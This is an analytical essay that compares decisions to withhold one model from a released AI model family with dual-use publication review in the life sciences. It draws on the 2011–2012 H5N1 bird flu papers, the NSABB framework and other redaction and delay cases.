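# Withholding one model from a released family, compared with dual-use publication review in the life sciences

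## Publication review and partial model release: the basic ideas

AI developers often release models in families, which are sets of models under one name or generation that differ in size, training data, specialisation or safeguards. Developers sometimes choose partial release, making most of a family available but withholding one member, one configuration or one set of capabilities because they think that part would help people do serious harm. Life scientists and journal editors have faced a comparable decision since the early 2000s. In publication review, they judge before a risky result comes out whether it should appear in full, in part, later, or only to some readers.

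Publication review and partial model release both raise the question of what justifies withholding one part of a body of work when most of it can be public. Answering it requires estimating how much harm that part would add and what legitimate users would lose without it. Both estimates are hard to make because the useful knowledge and the dangerous knowledge are often the same. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (National Research Council, 2004) calls this the dual-use dilemma and concludes that nobody can draw the line between legitimate and prohibited biology in advance or in categorical terms. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that the dilemma arises in AI both because people can put one system to good and bad uses and because they can modify a system that its developer built only for good ones.

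### Where publication review came from

*Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2017) traces concern about dual-use research to 2001, when researchers in Australia published a paper on a mousepox strain that killed even vaccinated mice. The anthrax letters that autumn made bioterrorism a public worry. After pressure from the American Society for Microbiology, the US National Academy of Sciences brought publishers, scientists and security experts together in Washington on 9 January 2003. A group of journal editors met separately the next day.

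*Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (Journal Editors and Authors Group, 2003), published in February 2003, made four points and carried 32 signatures, including those of the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. The editors promised to publish work in enough detail for others to reproduce it, since science cannot progress without independent verification. They also accepted that an editor may sometimes find that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefit to society, and that in such a case "the paper should be modified, or not be published". These two points can conflict, because a paper modified to remove key details may no longer be reproducible.

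The editors agreed that some information is too risky to print but offered no rule for identifying it, writing that "we cannot now capture it with lists or definitions". Fourteen years later, the National Academies found that the field still had no agreed guidelines on when to modify or withhold a paper. Hagmann, in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*, reported that some people saw the editors' statement as an attempt to head off heavy-handed government regulation.

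The National Research Council committee, chaired by Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had also signed the editors' statement, published its report the following year. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* lists seven classes of experiment that experts should discuss before anyone carries them out, or at least before anyone publishes them in full detail. One class is experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, and another is experiments that would make a pathogen more transmissible. The committee wanted review to begin early because researchers have often described their work to colleagues and at meetings before a journal receives the manuscript.

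For the publication stage, the committee recommended that scientists and journals govern themselves. It kept to a 1985 US directive that leaves fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and makes classification the only means of control, and it declined to endorse an intermediate category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology. The committee thought vague restrictions would scare scientists away from biodefence research, which it considered a bigger danger at the time than the occasional publication of something harmful. It also warned that American oversight would give little protection unless other countries adopted it. A company that withholds a model while its competitors release similar ones has much the same problem.

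The committee also asked for a standing advisory board. The US health secretary chartered the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in March 2004, and it first met on 30 June 2005, according to *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007), a briefing for the US Congress. The charter allowed up to 25 voting members from science, law, security and related fields, none of them federal employees. It also provided for non-voting representatives from the agencies that fund or conduct life-sciences research. The board advises the government and cannot itself forbid publication.

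It had only six manuscripts to judge between 2005 and 2012, according to the National Academies. Some people take the small number as a sign that dangerous papers are rare, while others think reviewers miss them. Nobody can tell which is right, because nobody collects figures across journals on the papers that editors rejected or changed for security reasons.

### The NSABB's 2007 framework

According to Shea, the NSABB's charter made it responsible for writing criteria for dual-use research and guidelines for weighing its risks and benefits. The board responded in June 2007 with its *Proposed Framework for the Oversight of Dual Use Life Sciences Research*.

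Almost any biology could count as dual-use, so the board began by defining a much smaller category, dual-use research of concern. This is research that, on current understanding, reviewers can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety, crops, animals, the environment or materiel. Because the definition is based on current understanding, reviewers don't have to guess at future science. The word "reasonably" excludes far-fetched scenarios, and "directly" excludes results that would become dangerous only after much more research.

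Under the framework, reviewers assess a result inside the category before anyone communicates it. They ask what is new in the result, whether someone could misuse it as it stands or only in combination with other information, and how soon. They also ask how the result would benefit public health or defence against the same threat, and how soon.

The reviewers then have more to choose from than printing or not printing:

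- **Content.** The authors can publish the paper as it is, add context such as the reasons for doing the work, or remove specified details, which is redaction.
- **Timing.** They can publish at once or wait until some agreed condition holds.
- **Distribution.** They can publish to everyone or share the full result only with readers who have a need for it.

The scheme improves on the editors' choice between modifying a paper and rejecting it, mostly because it separates measures with different drawbacks. A delay makes everyone wait for the work, while redaction can prevent other scientists from checking it. The 2011 dispute over two bird flu papers showed that limited distribution was the least developed option in practice.

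### Ways of releasing a model

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the software that uses them. A developer can let people use the model without giving them the file, and most of the choices about release follow from this distinction.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, looked at systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the ways of releasing them along a gradient with six levels:

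- **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists.
- **Gradual or staged release:** the developer releases the system in steps, and uses the time between them to watch for misuse and study possible harms.
- **Hosted access:** the model runs on the developer's servers, and people use it through a website or an app.
- **Cloud-based or API access:** the model stays on a remote server, but outside programmers can connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API), and may be able to adapt the model within limits.
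- **Downloadable:** users get a copy of the weights.
- **Fully open:** users also get the training data, the code and the documentation.

As a release becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study the system more easily, and the developer has less control over what they do with it.

Staged release differs from the other items on this list because it is more a way of moving along the gradient than a point on it. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in steps in 2019, and the model ended up downloadable. A leak can also cut the stages short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

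Solaiman treats the choice of who gets access as a separate decision, which she calls gating. Developers can gate hosted or downloadable models. Trusted access is a form of gating in which the developer vets users and usually lifts some safeguards for those it approves. Gating can also fail when people share passwords or screens, or when someone with a copy of the weights passes it on.

A model has open weights when anyone can download its parameters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that many models people call "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer keeps the training data and code private. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models. The framework lists benefits of open weights: outside researchers can check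 a developer's claims, hospitals and other holders of sensitive data can run a model on their own premises, and defenders can adapt a model to find flaws in their own systems. Withholding weights reduces these benefits, much as redacting a paper makes its results harder to reproduce.

Shevlane's structured access aims to keep more of the benefit. He observes that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. Both are far easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's servers.

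Shevlane concedes that controlling access to a model gives the developer a great deal of power over everyone else, and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access.

### Content, timing and distribution in a model family

The NSABB's options carry over to models fairly well:

| What changes | In a paper | In a model family |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Remove specified details | Filter the training data, or block certain topics |
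| Timing | Wait until a condition holds | Staged release |
| Distribution | Give the full text to selected readers | Trusted access |

The comparison is weakest for content. An editor who cuts a paragraph knows exactly what has been removed, but a developer who filters documents out of the training data can only hope that the dangerous capability goes with them. If the weights are public, someone else may be able to train it back in. The developer can instead leave the capability in the model and block its use, which has no equivalent for a paper. One way to do this is with a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that detects risky requests or outputs and stops or reroutes them.

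Researchers at Microsoft once tried something close to redaction. Their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code that it needed to generate text. As Shevlane tells it, this left users with either a model that produced nothing or, once they found substitute code online, a model that did everything. He concludes that practical, "how to" information has no sweet spot where a user knows enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. For software that seems right. For papers it is probably too strong, since a summary of a result can alert health agencies to a threat without explaining how to produce it. (It also tells a hostile laboratory that the thing is possible.)

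Delaying a paper and staging a model release are more alike in how they work than in what they are for. Both can give defenders a head start, meaning time with a capability before it becomes widely available, though that time is wasted if nobody uses it. A staged release can also give the developer evidence of how people use the part already released, whereas editors who hold back a paper learn nothing about how readers would have used it.

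Hosted models have a clear advantage in distribution. A selected reader of an unpublished paper keeps the information and has to be trusted from then on, whereas a vetted user of a hosted model can use the model but does not receive a copy. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, which would make the model worse for everyone who asks about medicine, or keep the data and turn away users who want diagnoses.

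### What can be taken back

The most basic difference between the two fields is how much can be undone after a mistake. If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can withdraw the capability, bar particular users or tighten the rules. A journal can retract a paper, but people who have read it still know what was in it.

Downloaded weights, like a published paper, cannot be recalled. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that a developer can ask download sites to stop offering a model, but people who already have copies can keep and share them. Tse and colleagues describe open-weight release as one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, and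 a fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set lower thresholds for concerning capabilities in open-weight models than in hosted ones.

So a developer deciding whether to publish weights is in roughly the same position as a journal editor, because neither can take back what they publish. A developer that opens a hosted service can correct a mistake later by revoking access, but only if it detects the misuse, and users keep the outputs they already have. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe in itself, given how often safeguards on hosted models have failed.

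### Marginal risk

Marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what available papers, tools and models already make possible, is a stronger test for withholding than irreversibility. Irreversibility alone does not justify withholding, since nearly everything scientists publish is irreversible and harmless. The NSABB applies similar reasoning when it asks what is new in a result.

Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps. The analyst first names the threat and the people who might carry it out, describes how much of that harm already happens without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add something, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those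 six studies could not show that open models had increased the risk to society, though their findings may still be correct.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) gives two examples of assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk that openly released models add beyond existing technology. It rates the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities as low for the models of early 2024, because attackers had long had similar tools and defenders could use the new ones too. It reports a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, with documented victims and few good defences. According to the paper, such assessments would change as models and defences improved.

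The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on the baseline. The same model can look risky compared with a web search but unremarkable compared with a rival model that anyone can already download. In a partial release, the baseline should include the released models in the family, because the withheld model matters only for what it would add to them. The baseline also changes over time. When a competitor publishes an equally capable model, the marginal risk of the withheld one falls. However, a long series of releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot.

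Even a good estimate of marginal risk would not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework provides no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks, leaves out the downsides of not releasing, and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. The NSABB asked reviewers to consider benefits alongside risks but gave them no common unit for comparing the two.

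## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In November 2011 the NSABB recommended publishing two bird flu papers without their methods and data, the first time it had recommended such redactions. Four months later it recommended publishing revised versions of both papers in full. In the meantime, US officials had tried and failed to set up a way to give the missing details to selected scientists, and this failure contributed a good deal to the board's change of mind.

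The papers were about H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Health officials feared that it might evolve to spread easily from person to person. In 2006 an expert panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, called for experiments on how that could happen. NIH then funded work by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin-Madison and Tokyo. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the panel paid close attention to laboratory safety, but one of its members recalled that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface".

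Both teams found that laboratory-modified viruses derived from H5N1 could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

Some of the results were already public when the NSABB first saw the manuscripts. Fouchier had presented his at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him describing the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Newspapers covered the story. The journals' editors and peer reviewers also had the full papers. The National Research Council had wanted to avoid this situation in 2004, when it asked for review before experiments began. Paul Keim, a microbiologist and the NSABB's acting chair, said the studies fell into at least two of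 the council's seven classes of experiment.

### The case for redaction

Eight NSABB members received the manuscripts by courier on 12 October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined them, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. They deliberated for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions, but that only approved scientists and health officials receive the methods and data. Under the board's 2007 framework, this combined a change in content with a limit on distribution.

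Keim told senators the following April that the members had unanimously opposed publishing the papers in full, but that the vote to recommend publishing redacted versions was split (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, hearing transcript, 2012).

The public learned of the advice on 20 December. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) reported that the Department of Health and Human Services agreed with the board and had passed its non-binding recommendations to the authors and editors. The board also wanted the authors to explain the purpose of the research and their safety precautions more fully.

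Twenty-two board members explained their reasons in a January 2012 *Science* article, which also appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They feared a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918 if someone used the papers to make a virus that spread between people and stayed as lethal as H5N1. They acknowledged that the risk was hard to assess because it depended on the intentions and abilities of people who might want to cause harm, and on how well prepared the public was. But they judged that the possible harm was unusually large and outweighed the benefit of publishing the details.

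They also thought that redaction would preserve most of the benefit. Before these experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. Governments could still learn from a redacted paper that the virus could do this, and prepare for it.

For some members the deciding point was how easily others could repeat the work. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, at first saw redaction as a slippery slope, but after seeing the data he concluded that publishing a full account would amount to handing out a recipe. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher at the University of Minnesota, stressed that publication could not be undone. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board also expected full publication to lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely. *Biosafety,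 biosecurity, and bioethics* treats accidental release as a secondary concern, behind deliberate misuse.

### The journals wait and the researchers pause

The NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) recounts that the journal editors were willing to consider redacted papers if flu researchers and surveillance laboratories had a way to get the full details. The government therefore had to build a distribution system before redaction could go ahead. While it tried, the journals published neither the full nor the redacted versions, so in practice the two papers were delayed.

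On 20 January 2012, a group of 36 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium. According to NIH (2012), it covered research to make highly pathogenic bird flu more transmissible in mammals, and any experiment with H5N1 viruses that could already spread between ferrets. US agencies that conducted or funded such work said they would also observe the moratorium.

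The NSABB had discussed a different moratorium, on communicating such results widely. The researchers' moratorium stopped new experiments but did not settle what should happen to the two papers. They later extended it, and *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that it lasted about a year.

### Why restricted sharing was hard to build

US officials could ask the authors and journals to leave details out, but under the 1985 directive they could control who saw those details only by classifying them. The studies had begun as unclassified work, and classifying them at that stage would probably have achieved little. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought the research should never have been funded, told Butler and Ledford that much of the information was already public and that the rest would probably leak.

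Redaction also made export controls a bigger problem, because these controls generally exempt openly published research. Scientists who withheld details from publication might need a licence to send them to a colleague abroad. The US government warned in a footnote to its March 2012 policy that restricting a publication may have consequences under export law.

Half of the work was also outside American control. The Dutch government treated sending Fouchier's paper to *Science* as an export that required a licence, which it granted in late April 2012. Collins (2012) acknowledged in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that Dutch law applied to Fouchier's work and that the Dutch government was conducting its own review. The licence concerned full publication. A scheme for restricted sharing would have had to satisfy export authorities in every country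 that sent or received the details.

The law was another obstacle. Collins, the director of NIH, told the board in March that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. Under the freedom-of-information laws, a public laboratory that received the details in confidence might have had to give them to anyone who filed a request.

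It was also unclear who would choose the recipients. The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 to look for a practical answer. Most were flu researchers, and the group included representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security and asked what criteria recipients should meet, which organisation would govern access, how it would send the details securely, and whether the recipients could keep them confidential. The WHO's report, reprinted by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, describes the practical problems as insurmountable. The recipients would have been scattered across many countries and types of institution, and a system for reaching them needed international agreement on security, governance and liability. According to Ken Berns, an NSABB member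 quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, no agency was willing to take on the job.

The plan also offended some of the countries with the most to gain from the research. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, WHO member states had adopted a framework for sharing flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw American redaction as keeping useful results from them. US officials worried that these countries would cooperate less in response.

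Even a working system might not have protected much. Some Geneva participants pointed out that the two teams had used well-known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out the redacted details. Casadevall had drawn the opposite lesson from the ease of the work. The two views are compatible, because redaction does little to stop an expert in flu genetics but more to stop someone who needs written instructions. How much it reduces the risk depends on how many people with harmful intentions need those instructions, and neither the board's article nor the WHO's report estimates that number.

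The Geneva group concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers and that full disclosure was better for public health. But before publication, it wanted a plan for explaining the studies to the public and a review of the biosafety and biosecurity questions they raised. It also wanted the moratorium to continue until authorities had set conditions for further work.

### The second review

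The US government then asked the NSABB to judge revised versions of the papers. The board met behind closed doors on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members had two hours to read the manuscripts in silence, with about 60 administrators and officials in attendance, and later questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. All 18 voting members present supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions, provided he first clarified some of the science.

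The votes differed mainly because Kawaoka's team had worked with a less dangerous virus. In its recommendation on Fouchier's paper, the board also said it did not want him to add any further information that would let someone make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.

The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's first reason: the revised manuscripts did not seem to allow misuse in the near term, because the viruses they described did not appear to be both highly lethal and airborne. Fouchier had explained in Geneva that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed. Some board members were not reassured. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publishing the Fouchier paper, told *Nature* that he had seen no new data to persuade him that the virus was less dangerous than natural H5N1.

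A second reason was that the details might help with surveillance. The board had seen then-unpublished epidemiological data suggesting that knowing the specific genetic changes might help health agencies recognise dangerous strains and decide which vaccines to stockpile. The majority conceded that these ideas needed more research.

Thomas Inglesby, who directed the Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, doubted the short-term value of the research. He told the Senate committee that surveillance programmes analysed very few viral sequences in real time, and that an infected flock would be culled whatever the sequence showed. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, answered that research often becomes useful as knowledge gradually accumulates. Inglesby accepted that as a general rule, but said that supporters of this research had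 claimed urgent practical benefits without making a compelling case for them. Inglesby's argument about the near-term benefit seems stronger, and the majority's own caveat supports it.

The board also heard a classified briefing from US intelligence officials. Keim told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the briefing left many members with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, while withholding the papers would probably have undesirable political consequences. He thought the briefing greatly affected the result. But he said the members, mostly academic scientists, had to take it largely on faith because the supporting evidence was classified at a higher level than the briefing.

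The WHO group had advised full publication, and the majority also feared that other governments would become less willing to share health information if the United States appeared to be withholding its own. This was a reason to publish even if the details were not very useful.

The board also considered the new US policy on dual-use research, which the government released on the first day of the meeting. The members expected the policy to catch similar projects earlier, though it did not make these two papers safer.

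By then the board could no longer realistically choose redaction. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had essentially ruled it out, leaving members to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The NSABB puts it more mildly, saying that officials had not yet identified a mechanism for controlled access but were still exploring the possibility. The two accounts differ little in practice, because no such mechanism existed when the members voted.

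The March vote is weak evidence that the board had come to consider the details harmless. Keim and several colleagues told *Nature* afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access, and Keim told senators that most of those who voted to publish were still troubled by the research. The board had also changed the question somewhat. In November it had asked whether the harm of publishing outweighed the benefit. In March it presumed in favor of openness unless there was a significant, near-term danger of direct misuse or a risk too great for any benefit to justify.

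In April Collins announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, a little over five months after the first recommendation, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### The dissent and Osterholm's letter

The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's revised paper could help someone misuse the research immediately. To them, his viruses appeared as dangerous as the natural strain they came from. They also doubted that H5N1 would evolve in nature as it had in the laboratory, and warned that too much attention to the mutations described in the papers could distract surveillance teams from more important ones. They agreed with the majority that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive results with selected people.

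Osterholm, one of the six, also objected to how officials had run the meeting. On 12 April he wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for supporting the board, and someone leaked the letter. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises it in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes. He wrote that the agenda and choice of speakers "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he did not allege a sinister motive. He said the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work had an interest in the result because they were doing similar research. He also said nobody from front-line H5N1 surveillance was there to test the claim that the data would help surveillance. He called the security briefing incomplete and useless, partly because it ignored the danger of irresponsible researchers repeating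 the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

Osterholm also complained that the board had only postponed the problem. Fouchier had told the meeting about a further result that was not in the manuscript, and Osterholm thought it would raise the same questions as soon as Fouchier tried to publish it.

CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) describes Patterson's reply of 25 April. She said Osterholm had misunderstood the meeting's purpose, which was to judge the revised manuscripts, not to reconsider the advice on the original ones. She said NIH had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and found no comments from him, and that officials from the WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented people working on surveillance and control. She added that the board's members were chosen for their impartial expertise and that many had found the security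 briefing thorough and helpful.

Osterholm wrote that he had recommended disinterested experts and that NIH had not invited them, but Patterson wrote that NIH had received no such suggestions from him. Fauci sided with Patterson and told senators that he trusted the intelligence officials to give the board what it needed.

Keim's testimony partly supports Osterholm. Keim agreed that the witness list was biased, since the main speakers were the investigators, who wanted their work published. But he thought experienced scientists could allow for this, and the long questioning of Fouchier somewhat supports that view. The criticism of the security briefing is harder to dismiss. Members could challenge Fouchier about his data, but they could not check the intelligence assessment, and Keim believed it had influenced them more than a little.

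NIH also had a conflict of interest, because it had funded the research, managed the board that reviewed it and funded some of the board's members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, admitted that the possible consequences of voting against NIH had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

### The US policy of March 2012

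The US policy on dual-use research moved review to an earlier stage. The NSABB had proposed something similar in its 2007 framework, which had gone years without an official response. The policy covered research the US government conducted or funded. Reviews focused on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, and on seven kinds of experimental effect, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or helping it resist treatment.

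Agencies had to search their current and proposed projects for work of this kind, decide which were dual-use research of concern, and agree with the researchers on ways to reduce the risks. They could change an experiment's design, strengthen security, or decide in advance how the researchers would communicate the results. If those measures were not enough, an agency could request voluntary redaction, classify the research, or refuse or withdraw funding.

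Fauci told the Senate committee that his institute had examined 381 outside grants and contracts and found 10 that counted as dual-use research of concern, seven of them on influenza. It had found none among 404 projects by its own scientists or in 147 manuscripts. Early review of the listed pathogens may therefore not be a great burden, although these numbers come from the institute that funded the work.

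Butler and Ledford report that Ebright welcomed the requirement to review proposals but thought it a serious weakness that nobody independent of the funding agencies would check their decisions. Keim made much the same objection. The policy also did not cover privately funded or foreign research unless US government money was involved, and it did not create the controlled-access system that both sides of the board had asked for.

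In November 2012 the NSABB proposed four attributes to define more precisely when a bird flu study might need restricted communication: the research produces strains that could do substantial harm to people or animals, the harm could occur in the near term, available countermeasures are inadequate, and someone could misuse the results with little further information and with easily obtained expertise and materials. A study might warrant restriction without having all four, and one attribute could outweigh the others. The board acknowledged that such assessments depend on informed but subjective judgments, and it left the design of a controlled-access system to further discussion among governments, publishers, scientists and the public.

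## Five other life-sciences papers: published, delayed or withheld in part

Few papers have met as much resistance as the two on bird flu. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research*, wrote that most, and perhaps all, papers describing dual-use research of concern had been published in full. They knew of no case before the autumn of 2013 in which details were cut from a life-sciences paper for security reasons.

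Editors have tried most of the options in the NSABB's 2007 framework at least once. In five other well-known cases between 2005 and 2025, journals published two papers in full, one of them after other journals had rejected it. They published a third about a month late and a fourth without its key data. A nonprofit holds the fifth paper's most sensitive material and shares it only with people it has vetted.

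### The 1918 flu virus

The flu pandemic of 1918 and 1919 killed tens of millions of people. In October 2005 scientists announced that they had worked out the virus's complete genetic sequence and rebuilt it. *Nature* published the sequence on 6 October, and *Science* published a paper on the rebuilt virus's effects in mice a day later, according to American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public-health agency, rebuilt the virus. CDC's *Reconstruction of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic Virus* dates the start of work on the whole virus to August 2005, which left about two months for experiments, peer review and any security review.

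*Science* had to decide whether to print the second paper. The journal consulted the directors of the CDC, the NIH institute for infectious diseases and the government's Office of Biotechnology Activities, who all thought the benefits far outweighed the risks. At the last minute Michael Leavitt, the US health secretary, insisted that the NSABB review the paper too, and the board approved it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Donald Kennedy, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, maintained that the 1985 directive on fundamental research allowed unclassified papers to be published whatever the board decided, and that the journal would have published this one even if the board had objected.

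Nothing was withheld, and Leavitt's request put publication in doubt only briefly. The review was not very convincing, because the CDC's director was judging her own agency's experiments. The NSABB was more independent, but it saw the work last and could not stop publication.

Fauci and Julie Gerberding, the CDC's director, explained themselves well. Their statement described the review and the expected benefits, and news reports quoted it widely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* partly credits the statement and an editorial in *Science* for the fairly calm public response.

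Whether the benefits arrived is disputed. *1918 And All That*, from Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky pathogen research, argues that the main findings were unsurprising and did not help anyone make a vaccine. The source is partisan, and vaccines were only one of the hoped-for benefits. The reviewers in 2005 compared forecasts of benefit and harm, and nobody had the job of checking later whether either forecast was right.

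### The milk paper

Earlier that year the same health department had tried harder to stop a paper. In it, Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and Yifan Liu, a graduate student, modelled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin into the US milk supply. They estimated the deaths and economic losses and proposed defences, including a test they thought would add about one cent to the cost of a gallon.

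The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) accepted the paper and planned to publish it on 25 May 2005. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, then wrote to Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, asking him not to release it. Simonson called the paper "a road map for terrorists" in the letter, as quoted in HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*. The Academy had already sent journalists an advance notice, which it withdrew.

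The department had advance warning. Wein said that he had met its officials the previous autumn, along with others from the White House, the Department of Homeland Security and the dairy industry. One health official, Stuart Nightingale, asked for the paper afterwards. According to Fox News' *Terrorists May Target Milk Supply*, Wein told reporters that he sent it, heard nothing back and assumed there was no problem.

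Academy leaders met government officials to discuss the objections, and the Academy's governing council then made the decision, India Environment Portal's *Know the devil* reports. The paper appeared in late June, four weeks late. The Scientist's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper after delay* quotes Alberts as saying that the journal was printing it "as originally accepted". In an accompanying editorial he argued, in effect, that the marginal risk was low, because a terrorist would learn nothing useful from the article about the quantities involved and the Academy could find nothing else in it that would matter to an attacker. According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, the health department was still objecting when the paper came out.

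During the four-week pause, academy officials learned that dairies had improved their processing since the attacks of 2001, so the country was perhaps safer than Wein and Liu had estimated. None of this went into the paper, which the journal printed without substantive changes, according to *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005). Wein thought PNAS had been right to pause and listen.

The delay is hard to defend as a safety measure, though, because nobody tied it to anything that would make the country safer. Publication could have waited until the dairies adopted the cheap test or confirmed that their new processing worked. The Academy reasonably used the time to decide whether to publish, but the health department could have started that argument when Wein first sent the paper. The dispute also drew the attention of several national news organisations to a technical article.

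### Botulinum toxin type H

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on what looked like the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. A team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health had discovered it in a sample from a baby with botulism. They named it type H and reported that the available antitoxins could not neutralise it. The papers left out the toxin's gene sequence, and the journal waived its usual rule that authors must put sequences in a public database.

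This redaction came with a condition for ending it. According to the journal's commentary, the authors would withhold the sequence "until appropriate countermeasures were developed". Helen Branswell reported in *Scientific American* that the journal intended to add the sequence to the scientific record once an antitoxin existed. For the bird flu papers in 2011, the NSABB had named no date or event after which everyone could read the methods and data.

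CIDRAP's *Biosecurity experts laud withholding of data on new toxin* reports that Casadevall and five other experts, including people from both sides of the bird flu dispute, praised the withholding of the toxin data. They still had questions about how journals should handle the next such paper. There were few precedents. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the nearest ones that David Relman and the journal's editor, David Hooper, could think of came from cryptography in the 1980s.

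Fouchier, whose own paper had been at the centre of that dispute, was less impressed and asked why the team had not waited for an antitoxin and then published everything. One of the journal's reviewers had also proposed holding the papers, for a year or two. This reviewer agreed that releasing the sequence at once was too risky, but thought that papers without it would be of little value to medicine or biodefence. Hooper replied to such criticism that the discovery was important enough for scientists to hear about promptly. That is a fair reason, since doctors would want to know about a toxin that their treatment could not stop, but they could do little with the warning. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher at Hannover Medical School, pointed out that without at least part of the sequence, laboratories could not build a test to tell whether a patient had been poisoned with the toxin.

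**Who decided**

Korch (2014) wrote in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, on behalf of the US health department, that officials had not recommended withholding the sequence and had set no conditions. They had talked to Arnon about his work but had never seen the manuscripts. This corrected two accounts that had misinformed the public for some months. According to the journal's commentary, a committee from several branches of the US government had reviewed and approved the manuscripts. The California department had told reporters that it withheld the sequence at the request of federal agencies.

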